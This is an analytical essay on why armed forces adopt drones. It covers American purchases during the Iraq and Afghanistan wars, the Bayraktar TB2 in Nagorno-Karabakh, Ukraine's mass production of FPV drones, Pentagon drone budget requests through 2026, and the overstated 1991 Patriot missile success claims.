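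The number of aircraft grew even faster, from 167 in 2002 to nearly 7,500 in 2010. But 5,346 of these were Ravens, small reconnaissance drones that a soldier launches by hand. There were only 161 Predators and 54 Reapers, the Predator's larger successor. The Pentagon had about 25 Ravens for every Predator or Reaper, which could fire missiles at distant targets. With the Raven, which fit in a rucksack, patrols could finally see what was behind the next building, as the Army had wanted to do with the Aquila.

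Funding for urgent wartime needs let commanders skip the usual competitions and tests, so they got new models quickly. They accepted aircraft that a peacetime buyer might have rejected. In 2005 the Predator had 20 serious accidents per 100,000 flying hours, compared with about 4 for the F-16 fighter. By 2009 the Predator's rate had fallen to 7.5, partly because crews had flown it so much. The House Intelligence Committee later complained that oversight had not kept up with the rush and that many inefficiencies remained. Even so, much of the funding continued after the wars. The Center for the Study of the Drone (2016), at Bard College, found that the Pentagon planned to buy only 31 drones in fiscal year 2017 because most of the big purchases were complete, yet it still sought about $4 billion for drone programmes.

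### Gates and the Air Force

The Air Force supplied the Predators, and Robert Gates, who became Secretary of Defense in December 2006, thought it was doing so too slowly. In a speech to Air Force officers in April 2008 he said that getting more surveillance aircraft to Iraq and Afghanistan had been "like pulling teeth". He set up a task force that reported to him and could find aircraft and money outside the services' usual procedures. The Pentagon aimed to keep 50 Predator and Reaper patrols in the air around the clock by 2011.

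Gates also had an older grievance. He recalled that in 1992, when he ran the Central Intelligence Agency, the Air Force had refused to share the cost of a pilotless aircraft. According to the preface to Ehrhard's study, the Air Force may have refused because it was then winding down a very expensive secret drone. If so, money may have mattered more than pilots' pride, but Gates never named the project.

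By 2008 the Air Force was already expanding its Predator force, and it had earlier sought control of all the services' larger drones. Gates changed the speed of the expansion more than its direction, although the dispute is often described as a civilian forcing a weapon on a reluctant service, as Posen's theory would predict. In June 2008 he removed the Air Force's civilian secretary and its chief of staff, but the reason he gave was their handling of nuclear weapons, so the sackings are weak evidence about drones. His task force also bought 37 small surveillance aircraft with crews aboard, which shows that he wanted constant watch over insurgents and that drones were one way to get it.

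### Nagorno-Karabakh and the TB2

On 27 September 2020 Azerbaijan attacked to recover Nagorno-Karabakh, a region that ethnic Armenian forces had held since the 1990s, and in six weeks it won back much of the territory. Azerbaijan's best-known weapon was the Bayraktar TB2, a Turkish drone that carries small laser-guided bombs. It also flew old unmanned biplanes over Armenian positions to draw fire and expose the air defences, much as Israel had used decoys in 1982. It then attacked the defences with TB2s and Israeli drones that crash into their targets.

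The Azerbaijani defence ministry published videos of the strikes almost daily, and public screens in the capital showed them. Drones that film their own attacks are unusually easy to publicise, because the footage is ready to broadcast. But the ministry chose the clips, so viewers saw only hits. Some clips showed targets hit by artillery or another weapon while a TB2 filmed, and viewers could easily credit the TB2 with those hits too.

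In May 2021 Poland became the first NATO country other than Turkey to buy the TB2 drone, which its defence minister said had proved itself in recent wars. Other buyers that year included Morocco, Turkmenistan, Ethiopia and Niger. Baykar, the manufacturer, reported exports of $664 million for 2021, before Ukraine's use of the drone brought it more publicity.

Azerbaijan's 2020 war explains only part of the demand for the TB2. Qatar and Ukraine had ordered the drone before 2020, and Turkey had already used it successfully in Libya and Syria. Azerbaijan bought its TB2s only months before the war, so those campaigns, or its alliance with Turkey, persuaded it. Demand for armed drones was also unmet, because the United States sold them to very few countries and China had been supplying many of the others. Price mattered too. Press reports commonly put a TB2 at about $5 million, a fraction of the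 cost of a Reaper. Poland's contract for 24 aircraft, with ground stations, training and other support, came to about $270 million, or $11 million for each aircraft, which was still cheap.

### Did drones defeat air defence?

Many commentators concluded from the videos that drones had shifted the advantage to the attacker. Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022) rejected this claim in *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War*. They also rejected the claims that drones reduce the need for ground troops and let weak states match strong ones.

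In their account, air warfare is a contest between hiding and finding. An aircraft tries to locate targets without being located, and a defender tries to do the same by moving, using camouflage and switching its radar on only briefly. Removing the pilot does not change this contest. The TB2 and similar drones fly slowly at medium altitude, so a modern, well-organised air defence can find them. To survive, they need jamming, trained crews and other aircraft. They tested this account on the wars in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh. Armenia's air defences in 2020 were mostly old Soviet systems, poorly suited to small, slow targets, and Azerbaijani infantry still had to take the key town of Shusha on foot.

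Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2021) questioned the idea of a drone revolution in an Italian policy report published before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so they did not fit their argument to that war. Later evidence largely supports them on drones the size of the TB2 and the Reaper. Ukraine's TB2s destroyed Russian vehicles and air defence systems in the first weeks of the invasion in 2022, but Ukraine largely stopped using them for strikes near the front once Russia had organised its air defences. In the spring of 2025 the Houthi movement in Yemen, which is not a major air power, shot down seven American Reapers in about six weeks.

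The argument is weaker for the small, cheap drones later used in large numbers in Ukraine, because an army can afford to lose thousands of them. Pettyjohn (2024), in *Drones are Transforming the Battlefield in Ukraine But in an Evolutionary Fashion*, still judged that drones had not changed the character of war, though both armies were by then using them all along the front. *The drone revolution?*, a later article, instead criticizes the debate for relying mostly on American interventions, which it considers too narrow a set of cases. This criticism applies less to Calcara and colleagues, who studied wars fought mainly by others.

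Their argument is consistent with the TB2 being a sensible purchase for customers such as Niger and Ethiopia, which were fighting opponents with little air defence. Even a vulnerable drone works well against such opponents.

### Which buyers moved, and why

The delay between a success and a lasting purchase shrank over fifty years, but not steadily.

| Success in combat | Buyer | Lasting purchase | Delay |
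|---|---|---|---|
| Lightning Bug over North Vietnam, December 1972 | US Air Force | Predator, April 1996 | 23 years |
| Israeli drones over the Bekaa Valley, June 1982 | US Navy | Pioneer, 1986, in small numbers | About 4 years |
| Predator over Bosnia, from July 1995 | US Air Force | Predator, April 1996 | 9 months |
| Armed Predator over Afghanistan, October 2001 | US armed forces | Thousands of drones of many types by 2010 | Under a year to the first increases, on a budget already rising |
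| TB2 in Nagorno-Karabakh, autumn 2020 | Poland and others | TB2, from 2021 | 6 to 12 months |

The long delay in adopting drones after Vietnam had a technical cause that success in combat could not remove. In the 1970s the Air Force had willing generals, a large budget and years of combat experience, but it still could not build a drone that navigated accurately, sent pictures over long distances and cost less to run than a fighter. GPS and satellite links solved the first two problems for large drones in the 1990s. Without them the Predator could not have watched a distant country for a day at a time. These advances do not explain the cases of the Raven, which works within a few miles of its operator, or the TB2s of 2020, which Azerbaijan controlled from the ground by radio.

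The best explanation for the large American purchases is that the United States was fighting wars that needed drones. In Iraq and Afghanistan the enemy hid among civilians, so commanders wanted to watch a house or a road for days. The enemy also had almost no air defences, so drones did not face the jamming and missiles that had ruined their prospects in Europe. Success in one war therefore led to a large purchase when the next war was of the same kind, which was not the case after Vietnam.

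Civilian leaders sometimes helped drones get adopted. Lehman got the Navy its Pioneers, and officials in the Secretary of Defense's office created the Predator when no service had asked for it. But civilians had also backed the joint programmes that failed in the early 1990s. Price did little to persuade the Americans, because drones kept costing more than their advocates promised. By 2011 the Pentagon was paying $211 million, including development, for each Global Hawk, a high-altitude surveillance drone. Price mattered much more to the TB2's customers, many of whom could not have afforded a Reaper even if the United States had agreed to sell one.

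## What has the war in Ukraine changed in how armed forces buy drones?

The war in Ukraine has turned small drones into a kind of ammunition. Before 2022 armed forces usually bought drones as aircraft, in dozens or hundreds, and expected to get them back. Ukraine and Russia now each make millions a year and expect to lose nearly all of them, and both have reorganised their forces and factories accordingly. Other governments have announced large plans but bought much less. For fiscal year 2027 the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for a single drone organisation, but Congress had granted none of it by early December 2026.

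### From hobby aircraft to ammunition

Ukrainian forces had used small drones since 2014, first to observe and to correct artillery fire, and by 2015 to drop explosives, according to *Game of drones*, an analysis by Nieczypor and Matuszak for the Centre for Eastern Studies in Warsaw. When Russia launched its full-scale invasion in February 2022, the TB2 got the publicity, but soldiers and volunteers were also flying quadcopters, four-rotor camera drones sold to hobbyists, most of them made by the Chinese company DJI. Units kept using them at the front after the TB2 had largely gone, because they could afford to replace them.

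The first-person-view (FPV) drone, which came to dominate the fighting, grew out of another hobby, drone racing. Its pilot wears goggles that show the view from its camera and steers it, with an explosive charge attached, into the target. A basic model costs a few hundred dollars and flies only once, so an army's demand for these drones, as for shells, depends on how fast it uses them up. Nieczypor and Matuszak put a Ukrainian brigade's use in 2025 at several hundred a month and its needs at about 2,500. At 2,500 a month each, a hundred brigades would need 3 million a year.

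Ukraine started buying drones on this scale because it was short of artillery shells, not because a battle had impressed its officials. The shortage was especially severe in the winter of 2023–24, when Congress delayed American aid. Ukraine's leaders also hoped that drones would make up for a shortage of soldiers. As with the Americans in Iraq, need drove the purchases, and results at the front showed which purchases to repeat.

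Ukraine's figures suggest that most FPV drones miss or fail. Its drones made almost 820,000 successful strikes in 2025, all confirmed on video, according to the defence minister's count in Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Drone Troops Claim Big Russian Kill Scores* (2026). The armed forces received 3 million FPV drones that year (Hubina, *Ukraine's Armed Forces obtain 3 million FPV drones in 2025*, 2025). If they used them all, they needed between three and four for each hit. The true number is probably higher, because the strike count includes larger drones that drop bombs and return. Nieczypor and Matuszak estimate that 60 to 80 per cent of FPV strikes fail to destroy their targets, largely because of armour and jamming.

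Even so, *Results of Ukraine’s Defense Industry in 2025* (2026), by the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine, attributes 60 per cent of Russian losses to FPV drones. That share may be too high, because drones film their own hits and counts based on video will miss some of the losses caused by artillery.

### What the two countries produce

Nearly all the production figures come from governments at war. For Ukraine, Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026* (2026) gives totals from 2023 onwards, and *Ukraine Eyes Drone Production Topping 7 Million Units* (Wall, 2026) gives the Defence Ministry's figures for 2025 and 2026. President Volodymyr Zelensky gave a higher number in July 2026 (Struck-Feshchenko, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*, 2026). For Russia, The Moscow Times (2025) reported a total from President Vladimir Putin. The later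 figures for Russia are Ukrainian estimates, reported in RBC-Ukraine's *Russia plans millions of FPV drones this year* (2026) and Romanenko's *Russia deploying additional forces to counter Ukrainian UAVs* (2026).

| Year | Country | Drones | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Ukraine | 800,000 | Euromaidan Press |
| 2024 | Ukraine | 2.2 million | Nieczypor and Matuszak; Euromaidan Press |
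| 2024 | Russia | 1.5 million of all types | Putin, in The Moscow Times |
| 2025 | Ukraine | More than 4 million | Defence Ministry, in Wall |
| 2025 | Russia | About 4 million FPV drones | Implied by the Ukrainian General Staff, in RBC-Ukraine |
| 2026 | Ukraine | More than 7 million planned; 10 million a year by July | Defence Ministry, in Wall; Zelensky, in Struck-Feshchenko |
| 2026 | Russia | 7.3 million FPV drones planned | Ukrainian military intelligence, in Romanenko |

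Zelensky's figure of 10 million drones may be what factories could make rather than what they deliver. TechRadar describes it as capacity, and in January Ukraine's security council had put capacity for FPV drones alone at more than 8 million.

Estimates of Russian drone output conflict, though both the Russian and Ukrainian figures show rapid growth. Russian state statistics show output rising by 68 per cent on average in 2025, according to a Bloomberg report summarised by Ukrainian News. Applied to Putin's figure of 1.5 million, that gives about 2.5 million drones. The Ukrainian General Staff's estimate implies 4 million, even though it covers only FPV drones. The Russian statistics may measure value or miss small workshops, while Ukrainian commanders have a reason to overstate Russian output because they are asking allies for help.

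Russia's other mass-produced drone began as an import, the Iranian Shahed, which flies a programmed route for hundreds of kilometres and crashes into its target. Russia received its first shipment in mid-August 2022, according to CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran*, and now builds its own version, the Geran. A Ukrainian intelligence official quoted by the Odessa Journal said that Russia's orders rose from about 12,000 in 2024 to more than 100,000 for 2026. But UNITED24 Media breaks the 2026 plan into about 60,000 strike drones and 50,000 cheap decoys, so orders for strike drones grew about fivefold. Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, claims that Russia makes more than 400 long-range drones a day, according to Ukrinform's *Syrskyi*. That would be more than 146,000 a year, well above the plan, so it probably describes a month of high output.

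### A separate service and a new way of ordering

Ukraine formed its first drone assault companies in early 2023, and in June 2024 it created the Unmanned Systems Forces, a separate branch of the armed forces. The change met resistance even in an army fighting for survival. According to Nieczypor and Matuszak, the branch's first commander, Vadym Sukharevskyi, wanted to go further, but Syrskyi underrated drones at the time and blocked him. Rosen's theory predicts this kind of struggle inside a service. In mid-2025 the command passed to Robert Brovdi, who had been a businessman before 2022.

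Russia copied Ukraine's separate drone branch within about a year and a half. Putin ordered the Russian branch in autumn 2025, according to the Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service. Syrskyi said it had 80,000 people and that Russia planned to double it in 2026. Military innovations rarely spread so fast, but the two armies could watch each other every day.

Russia's success with fibre-optic drones also led Ukraine to adopt a weapon it had earlier tried and dropped. Jamming may have stopped up to 75 per cent of both sides' drones in 2024 by cutting the radio link to the pilot. A fibre-optic drone is controlled through a cable that unwinds behind it, so it has no radio link to jam. Ukraine had such drones in 2023 but dropped them in favour of software that steers a drone over its last few hundred metres. Russia introduced fibre-optic drones in the summer of 2024, and their mass use from early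 2025 helped it push Ukrainian troops out of the Kursk region. Ukraine tested its own in March 2025 and began issuing them in April.

Ukraine's drone buying was disorderly at first. The state did not supply enough drones to many units, so volunteers raised money and assembled drones in home workshops. Spreading production across workshops made it hard to bomb, but the Unmanned Systems Forces ended up with more than 250 models. In December 2024 the government required suppliers to certify their drones, which slowed deliveries and created opportunities for bribery. In 2024 the state signed contracts for 1.6 million drones worth 114 billion hryvnias, an average of about $1,700 each. Only 15.4 billion hryvnias of that went through open tenders.

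In mid-2025 Ukraine's Defence Ministry opened DOT-Chain Defence, an online platform where brigades order FPV drones directly from approved manufacturers. A parallel scheme awards units points for hits confirmed on video, and units can spend the points on more equipment. Both let the people who fly drones choose which ones they get, something armed forces rarely allow. But most buying in 2025 was still central, since by Hubina's figures 200,000 drones arrived through DOT-Chain and 2.4 million through the ministry's central procurement agency.

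### The strike on the bomber bases

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service used small drones to attack air bases across Russia, including one in Siberia. Its agents had hidden the drones under the roofs of wooden cabins carried on lorries, which were parked near the bases by drivers who apparently did not know what they were carrying. The roofs were opened by remote control, and pilots flew the drones over Russian mobile phone networks. The drones used ArduPilot, free autopilot software that began as a hobbyists' project. Ukraine called the operation Spider Web and said 117 drones had hit 41 aircraft. American officials told reporters that about 20 had been hit and about 10 destroyed. Even the lower figure was a serious loss, because Russia no longer builds some of the bombers that were hit.

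The attack had less effect on purchases than its fame suggests. The drones were ordinary and had short ranges, and getting them to their targets took lorries and about eighteen months of secret preparation. Another country could buy the same drones without being able to repeat the operation. The attack did make governments worry about aircraft parked in the open. Five days later, President Trump signed executive orders on drone production and defending American airspace, but officials could hardly have drafted them in that time.

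### Chinese parts on both sides

Ukraine's defence minister says most of the country's drones are made at home, but they are often only assembled there. China supplies motors, lithium batteries, cameras, carbon fibre and electronics, and about 90 per cent of the fibre-optic thread on the market. In 2024 Ukraine imported almost 600,000 finished drones of up to 7 kilograms from China, which was 98 per cent of its imports in that class. China's share was about 32 per cent for drones of 7 to 25 kilograms and 9.5 per cent for heavier ones.

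DJI suspended sales to both Ukraine and Russia in April 2022, and in September 2023 China began to require export licences for some drones and parts. Neither measure stopped the trade. In May 2025 Zelensky said that China had halted deliveries to Ukraine and the European Union, but Nieczypor and Matuszak found no sign of this in customs data. Most of the goods travel through third countries. Polish drone exports to Ukraine rose from €139 million in 2023 to €482 million in 2024.

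China can target a single company. After it imposed sanctions on the American drone maker Skydio in October 2024, the company lost its battery supplier and had to ration batteries to one per drone. Nieczypor and Matuszak may therefore underestimate the risk when they conclude that China could hurt Ukraine only by cutting off supplies to everyone, which they think unlikely.

Western export controls have also had trouble keeping drone components from Russia. Iran set up new companies to help Russia buy components after the United States imposed sanctions on the old ones, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russia's drone pipeline* (2026), and investigators keep finding foreign parts in the wreckage of Geran drones. Many of the same motors, chips and batteries go into cameras, toys and electric bicycles, so a government cannot easily stop the military trade without stopping the civilian one.

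Small drones, unlike GPS, had a civilian market before a military one, and FPV drones have spread as quickly as Horowitz's theory would predict. A government that refuses Chinese parts, as the Pentagon does, pays more and loses some of the benefit of that civilian market. The United States makes about 100,000 combat drones a year, according to a Bloomberg estimate cited by Euromaidan Press.

### Replicator and its successor

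In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then the Deputy Secretary of Defense, announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of autonomous drones within two years. Officials called the drones "attritable", meaning cheap enough to lose. Congress gave Replicator $200 million in the 2024 spending bill, far less than Hicks had predicted (Albon, 2024, *Replicator gets $200 million in newly released defense spending bill*). By August 2025 the Pentagon had reportedly received hundreds of drones rather than thousands. Difficulties in fielding the drones, as well as limited funding, held the plan back.

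The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, or DAWG, absorbed Replicator in late 2025. According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG*, the group received $225.9 million in fiscal year 2026, and in April 2026 the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for fiscal year 2027, about 240 times as much. This exaggerates the growth in drone spending, because the group was new and the services had their own drone budgets. DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* reports a total of about $75 billion for drones, defences against them and some related weapons, compared with $16.5 billion requested a year earlier. The categories do not match exactly, but this increase of between four and five times is a better measure.

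Less than a third of the main sum would buy drones. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*, breaks down $53.6 billion of it as follows:

| Purpose | Request |
|---|---|
| Buying unmanned systems | $16.9 billion |
| Defences against drones | $14.4 billion |
| Supplying forces under attack | $13.5 billion |
| Software that lets drones work together | $4.5 billion |
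| Institutions and personnel | $4.3 billion |

Only about $1 billion of the request was in the base budget, which Congress sets through annual spending bills. The Pentagon wanted the other $53.6 billion through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain budget legislation by a simple majority instead of the 60 votes most bills need in practice. This money counts as "mandatory", meaning that a law other than an annual spending act provides it. The armed services committees write the defence part instead of the appropriations committees. Pentagon officials said they chose reconciliation mainly because they saw the drone money as a one-time boost and would have more freedom over when to spend it.

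In 2025 Congress provided about $152 billion for defence through reconciliation. The Senate Appropriations Committee complains in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* that the Pentagon had committed only half of that money almost a year later. The committee also notes that temporary funding bills do not extend programmes funded this way, and argues that companies will not build factories on the basis of a single payment. The committee is defending its own powers, but its argument about factories is a good one, since an army that uses up drones needs to replace them every year.

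### What Congress had granted by December 2026

The $53.6 billion made little progress. In June, *'A terrible risk'* (Novelly, 2026) reported that senators who write the spending bills doubted there would be another defence reconciliation bill. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026), updated on 3 September, lists three versions from the House, its committees and the Senate Armed Services Committee. All three contained the $1 billion from the base budget, but none had become law. The Senate committee's version would also restrict the group's funds until the Pentagon delivered overdue reports.

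Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was still asking for about $50 billion through reconciliation in October. Oliverio treats this as separate from the $53.6 billion, but the Congressional Research Service lists the $53.6 billion as mandatory money, so the two are probably much the same request. On 23 November, Beinart reported in *Coons* (2026) that Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defence spending subcommittee, thought Congress was "out of time" for reconciliation.

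The Senate Appropriations Committee offered a smaller sum through the ordinary route. Its *Defense, 2027* summarises a bill with $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them, including an additional $3 billion for the group. If that comes on top of the $1 billion requested, the group would get about $4 billion, roughly 7 per cent of what the Pentagon wanted but about 18 times its 2026 budget. This bill was not law either. Trapnell's *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (2026) reports that a stopgap was funding the government until 11 December and that Congress was likely to pass another. Stopgaps generally keep agencies at existing funding levels.

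Legislators were more willing to reorganise the armed forces than to pay for drones. The Senate's defence policy bill would create a robot warfare command under a four-star general (Novelly, 2026, *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*).

### Britain, Germany and Taiwan

European governments have spent much of their drone money on Ukraine's forces. Rozouvan's *UK planning to supply Ukraine with 100,000 UAVs* reports that Britain planned to deliver that number by the end of April 2026 as part of a £350 million programme, after delivering more than 10,000 the year before. A British defence review published the same week promised more than £4 billion over several years for autonomous systems for Britain's own forces. Britain is also to make interceptors, drones that chase and destroy other drones, to a Ukrainian design, and Germany is to mass-produce other Ukrainian models.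 Donating drones pays for factories and teaches officials how to buy drones quickly, but it does not mean that British or German forces have adopted them.

Germany's governing parties decided to allow armed drones in their coalition agreement of November 2021, before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In April 2022, six weeks after the invasion, a parliamentary committee approved missiles for the country's leased Heron TP drones, ending a dispute of almost ten years. The invasion may have hurried the vote, but it did not cause the change in policy.

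Taiwan mainly changed the scale of its drone buying. In July 2025 its defence ministry published plans to buy nearly 50,000 drones over 2026 and 2027 and barred Chinese parts. Taiwan is arming because of China and was building drones before 2022, but Ukraine's experience is the most likely reason it plans to buy tens of thousands of cheap ones.

### Ukraine, China or Iran?

American purchases reflect all three. The first stated motive was rivalry with China. Hicks presented Replicator as an answer to China's advantage in numbers, and Breaking Defense describes its drones as intended particularly for the Pacific. The Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest, and an ordinary FPV drone flies only 10 or 20 kilometres. A force preparing to fight there needs drones with longer ranges, drones that travel by sea, and a way to supply its troops. That last need may explain the $13.5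 billion for supplying forces under attack.

The war in Ukraine has provided evidence that cheap drones work in large numbers. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, explaining the 2027 request to DefenseScoop, pointed to Ukraine's ability to fight drones with drones cheaply and on a large scale. The American LUCAS is a copy of the Shahed, which Iran designed, but it was Russia that showed in Ukraine what the Shahed could do when built in large numbers. CSIS describes the American programme as an attempt to replicate Russia's success.

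The war with Iran began too late to explain the new programmes. The United States and Israel attacked at the end of February 2026, after the Pentagon had begun its campaign for "drone dominance" in July 2025 and set up the DAWG later that year. Trump had also already called for a $1.5 trillion defence budget in January 2026. The war could still have changed how officials divided that total, though the White House sought money for the war separately, in a supplemental request in June.

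Iran's drones had more influence on American spending on defence against drones, and that influence also began before the 2026 war. In January 2024 a drone launched by an Iranian-backed militia killed three American soldiers in Jordan, and that September the Pentagon made protection against small drones the second phase of Replicator. The 2026 war made the problem much more urgent, as Iran fired hundreds of drones at Gulf states and American bases in the first days. Defenders often fired missiles such as the Patriot at them, which costs about $4 million, while a Shahed costs tens of thousands of dollars. But Senate appropriators responded chiefly by funding more missiles. Their bill has $32 billion for additional defensive interceptors, about five times its total for drones and defences against them.

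The war with Iran also led Gulf governments to turn to Ukraine for interceptor drones costing a few thousand dollars and crews who knew how to use them. Ukraine sent specialists to the region. It could meet the demand only because it had developed the interceptors and spent years shooting down Shaheds, the same type of drone, which Russia had been using against its cities since 2022.

The interceptors may not keep their advantage for long. Russia has responded by moving to faster, jet-powered drones, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia builds 3,000 jet drones monthly to counter Ukrainian interceptors, HUR says*. Ukraine's military intelligence estimates that Russia makes about 3,000 of the newest types a month, some with Chinese engines. A government that stocked up in 2026 on interceptors built to catch the slower Shahed may need a different model if its enemy also switches to jet-powered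 drones.

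## When does a combat success mislead, or lead to nothing?

A combat success misleads people most easily when they can watch the fighting but cannot check the result. In the 1991 Gulf War, television viewers saw Patriot missiles explode beside Iraqi Scud missiles over Israel and Saudi Arabia, and officials announced that the Patriots had stopped nearly all of them. By April 1992 the US Army had lowered its estimate of the Patriots' success rate from 96 to 59 per cent, and auditors could find strong evidence for only about 9 per cent. By then Congress had voted a record sum for missile defence. Other successes were real but changed little, because the officers who saw them drew a different conclusion.

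### Why the Patriot seemed to work

The Patriot began as an anti-aircraft missile, and the Army adapted it in the late 1980s to intercept short-range ballistic missiles. The United States had three of the newest interceptors when Iraq invaded Kuwait and 480 by January 1991, according to *Evaluation of U.S. Army Assessment of Patriot Antitactical Missile Effectiveness* (Hildreth, 1992), a review for Congress. Iraq's Scuds were Soviet missiles that Iraqi engineers had lengthened to double their range to about 600 kilometres. They usually broke up on the way down, leaving the warhead at the front of a stream of debris. *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999) estimates that Patriot crews fired at least one interceptor at each of about 44 Scuds.

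As a Patriot flew past its target, a fuse set off its warhead, which threw out fragments that could destroy a Scud's warhead from perhaps 5 to 10 metres away. A Patriot that found no target blew itself up as a safety measure, so viewers saw a bright flash in the sky in both cases. The crews' screens were not much better, because they showed a symbol whenever an interceptor detonated at about the expected moment, although the fuse could go off at up to six times the distance at which it was likely to destroy anything. The House Committee on Governmental Operations also found, in *Performance of the Patriot Missile in the Gulf War*, that at least 45 per cent of the 158 Patriots launched had gone after debris or false targets. As with the legislator in the earlier example, these reports of success deserved little weight, because a useless interceptor would have produced almost as many of them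 as a perfect one.

The success figures claimed for the Patriot missile fell as people checked them. Time's *Was Gulf War Hardware Oversold?* reports the claim by Norman Schwarzkopf, the American commander, and The Christian Science Monitor's *New US House Committee Report Will Say Patriot Missile Failed* (1992) reports President Bush's.

| Date | Who | Result |
|---|---|---|
| During the war | Schwarzkopf | 33 successes out of 33 |
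| 15 February 1991 | Bush | 41 Scuds intercepted out of 42 |
| March 1991 | Army | 96 per cent |
| May 1991 | Army | 69 per cent |
| April 1992 | Army | 59 per cent |
| September 1992 | GAO | Strong evidence for 9 per cent, weaker evidence for another 16 |

The Army's last figure for the Patriot combined a claimed success rate of 70 per cent over Saudi Arabia with one of 40 per cent over Israel. There were about 28 engagements over Saudi Arabia and 16 over Israel, which gives 26 successes out of 44. The Army counted an engagement as a success if the Patriot destroyed the Scud's warhead, turned it into a dud, or pushed the Scud off course so that it did no significant damage in the defended area.

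The evidence for all this was thin. Patriot units did not normally run data recorders, apparently because the Army feared that they would cause malfunctions. Damage on the ground could have settled many cases, but one engineer carried out the Army's main survey in Saudi Arabia. He spent 24 days there, covered about a third of the engagements, and often reached the craters after someone had filled them in. If nobody reported damage, the survey counted the warhead as destroyed by the Patriot, even though many Scuds came down in the desert or the sea. Some Scuds that no Patriot had engaged also broke up and landed as duds, which the Army would have cited as evidence of hits if a Patriot had been nearby.

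In *Operation Desert Storm* (1992), GAO accepted Patriot fragments in Scud wreckage, for example, as strong evidence that a Patriot had destroyed a Scud. For another 16 per cent of engagements, the Army had data showing that a Patriot came close to a Scud, which does not prove that it destroyed anything. GAO concluded that nobody could say how well the Patriot had performed, because the Army had not collected the necessary data.

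### The Army's defence and the television tapes

Major General Jay Garner told the House committee in April 1992 that the Patriot had delivered "a miracle performance". He conceded that the Army had no scientific proof, but said it had collected what it could during a war. Charles Zraket, a former president of the MITRE Corporation, which does research for the Pentagon, made a better argument. He said that a Scud carried 500 to 600 pounds of explosive, enough to demolish most houses, and that more than 30 had fallen on inhabited areas in both Israel and Saudi Arabia, so the lack of catastrophic damage meant that something was stopping them. That argument depends on damage having fallen once the Patriots arrived, but Theodore Postol, a physicist at MIT, found that damage in Israel was somewhat greater afterwards. The difference was not statistically significant, but it was hard to reconcile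 with a 96 per cent success rate.

The Patriot may also have been valuable even if it hit few of its targets. Hildreth and Zinsmeister (1991), in *The Patriot Air Defense System*, report that almost no one disputed that it helped keep Israel out of the war. Israel's entry could have split the coalition against Iraq, and the Patriot could reassure the Israeli public as long as people believed it worked.

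Postol and his MIT colleague George Lewis then collected the television networks' tapes, unedited where possible. A video camera records 30 frames a second, and a Scud falling at 2 kilometres a second travels almost 70 metres between frames, so Postol and Lewis used that distance as a scale. They counted a Patriot as a clear miss only if its burst appeared at least three frames' travel from the Scud, which is about 200 metres if the camera saw the Scud from the side. Because Patriots approached Scuds nearly head-on, filming from another angle shortened the gap and the scale in the same proportion.

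By this test, 24 of 32 attempts were clear misses. In the other eight, the flash briefly hid the Scud, so Postol and Lewis followed the object that emerged and looked for an explosion on the ground. Including those with less complete footage, they scored 29 engagements in all. They judged 28 to be failures, could not settle one, and found no sign that a Patriot had destroyed any warhead.

The physicist Peter Zimmerman objected that video cameras are too slow to show whether a Patriot hit a Scud. A Patriot that detonated just in front of a Scud would appear behind it in the next frame, so a hit would look like a miss. GAO's *Postol's Video Analysis* (1992) reported that experts in universities, industry and government agreed that the tapes could not settle the matter, though GAO did no technical review of the tapes itself. Sullivan and colleagues, a panel appointed by the American Physical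 Society, did examine the method. They found that Zimmerman was right about the delay, but that it could account for an error of only one frame's travel. The clear misses were at least three frames away, too far for the delay to explain. The panel also found the other objections largely unconvincing, although it had no access to the Army's classified scores.

Postol and Lewis were sure that at least 27 of their 29 engagements were separate events. Even if Patriots destroyed every warhead outside the sample, the success rate could not have been much above 40 per cent, so the tapes are inconsistent with the Army's figure of 59 per cent. The rate was most likely between zero and 25 per cent, the share of engagements for which GAO found any evidence of success. We can infer little from this about the interceptors that later Patriot batteries fire, some of which destroy a missile by colliding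 with it.

### The money came before the correction

President Reagan had started the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), known as "Star Wars", in 1983 to protect the United States from Soviet nuclear missiles. SDI had contributed nothing to the Patriot, as its own director said. But on 29 January 1991, while Patriots were in the news every night, President Bush praised them in his State of the Union address and announced that SDI would aim to stop smaller attacks. On 15 February he told workers at Raytheon, the Patriot's manufacturer, that the missile was "proof positive that missile defense works". In April, the Heritage Foundation paper *For Strategic Defense* (Spring, 1991) cited the broadcasts as a reason for Congress to look again at SDI's budget.

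In November Congress gave SDI $4.15 billion for fiscal year 1992, its highest funding ever. That was about $1 billion more than the year before and $1 billion less than Bush requested. John Pike, an analyst and critic of the programme, told the Los Angeles Times that SDI had been in serious trouble a year earlier, but "people saw the Patriot on CNN, and they thought it worked" (*'Star Wars' Program Blooms as Cold War Fades*, 1991).

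The Patriot was only one reason that support for missile defence grew. Bush's new plan would cost a small fraction of Reagan's, which won over some Democrats, and the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991 raised fears about who controlled Soviet missiles. Bush announced the plan in January, twelve days after the air war began, which was too soon for the war to have inspired its design. Congress had also been pressing the Pentagon for a defence against short-range missiles since the early 1980s, and in 1990 it provided $218 million for a new programme. The footage did correctly show that Iraq would fire missiles at a much stronger enemy despite the risk of retaliation. It was a poor guide only to whether a defence would work, especially against nuclear warheads, which fall faster and would cause a disaster if even one got through.

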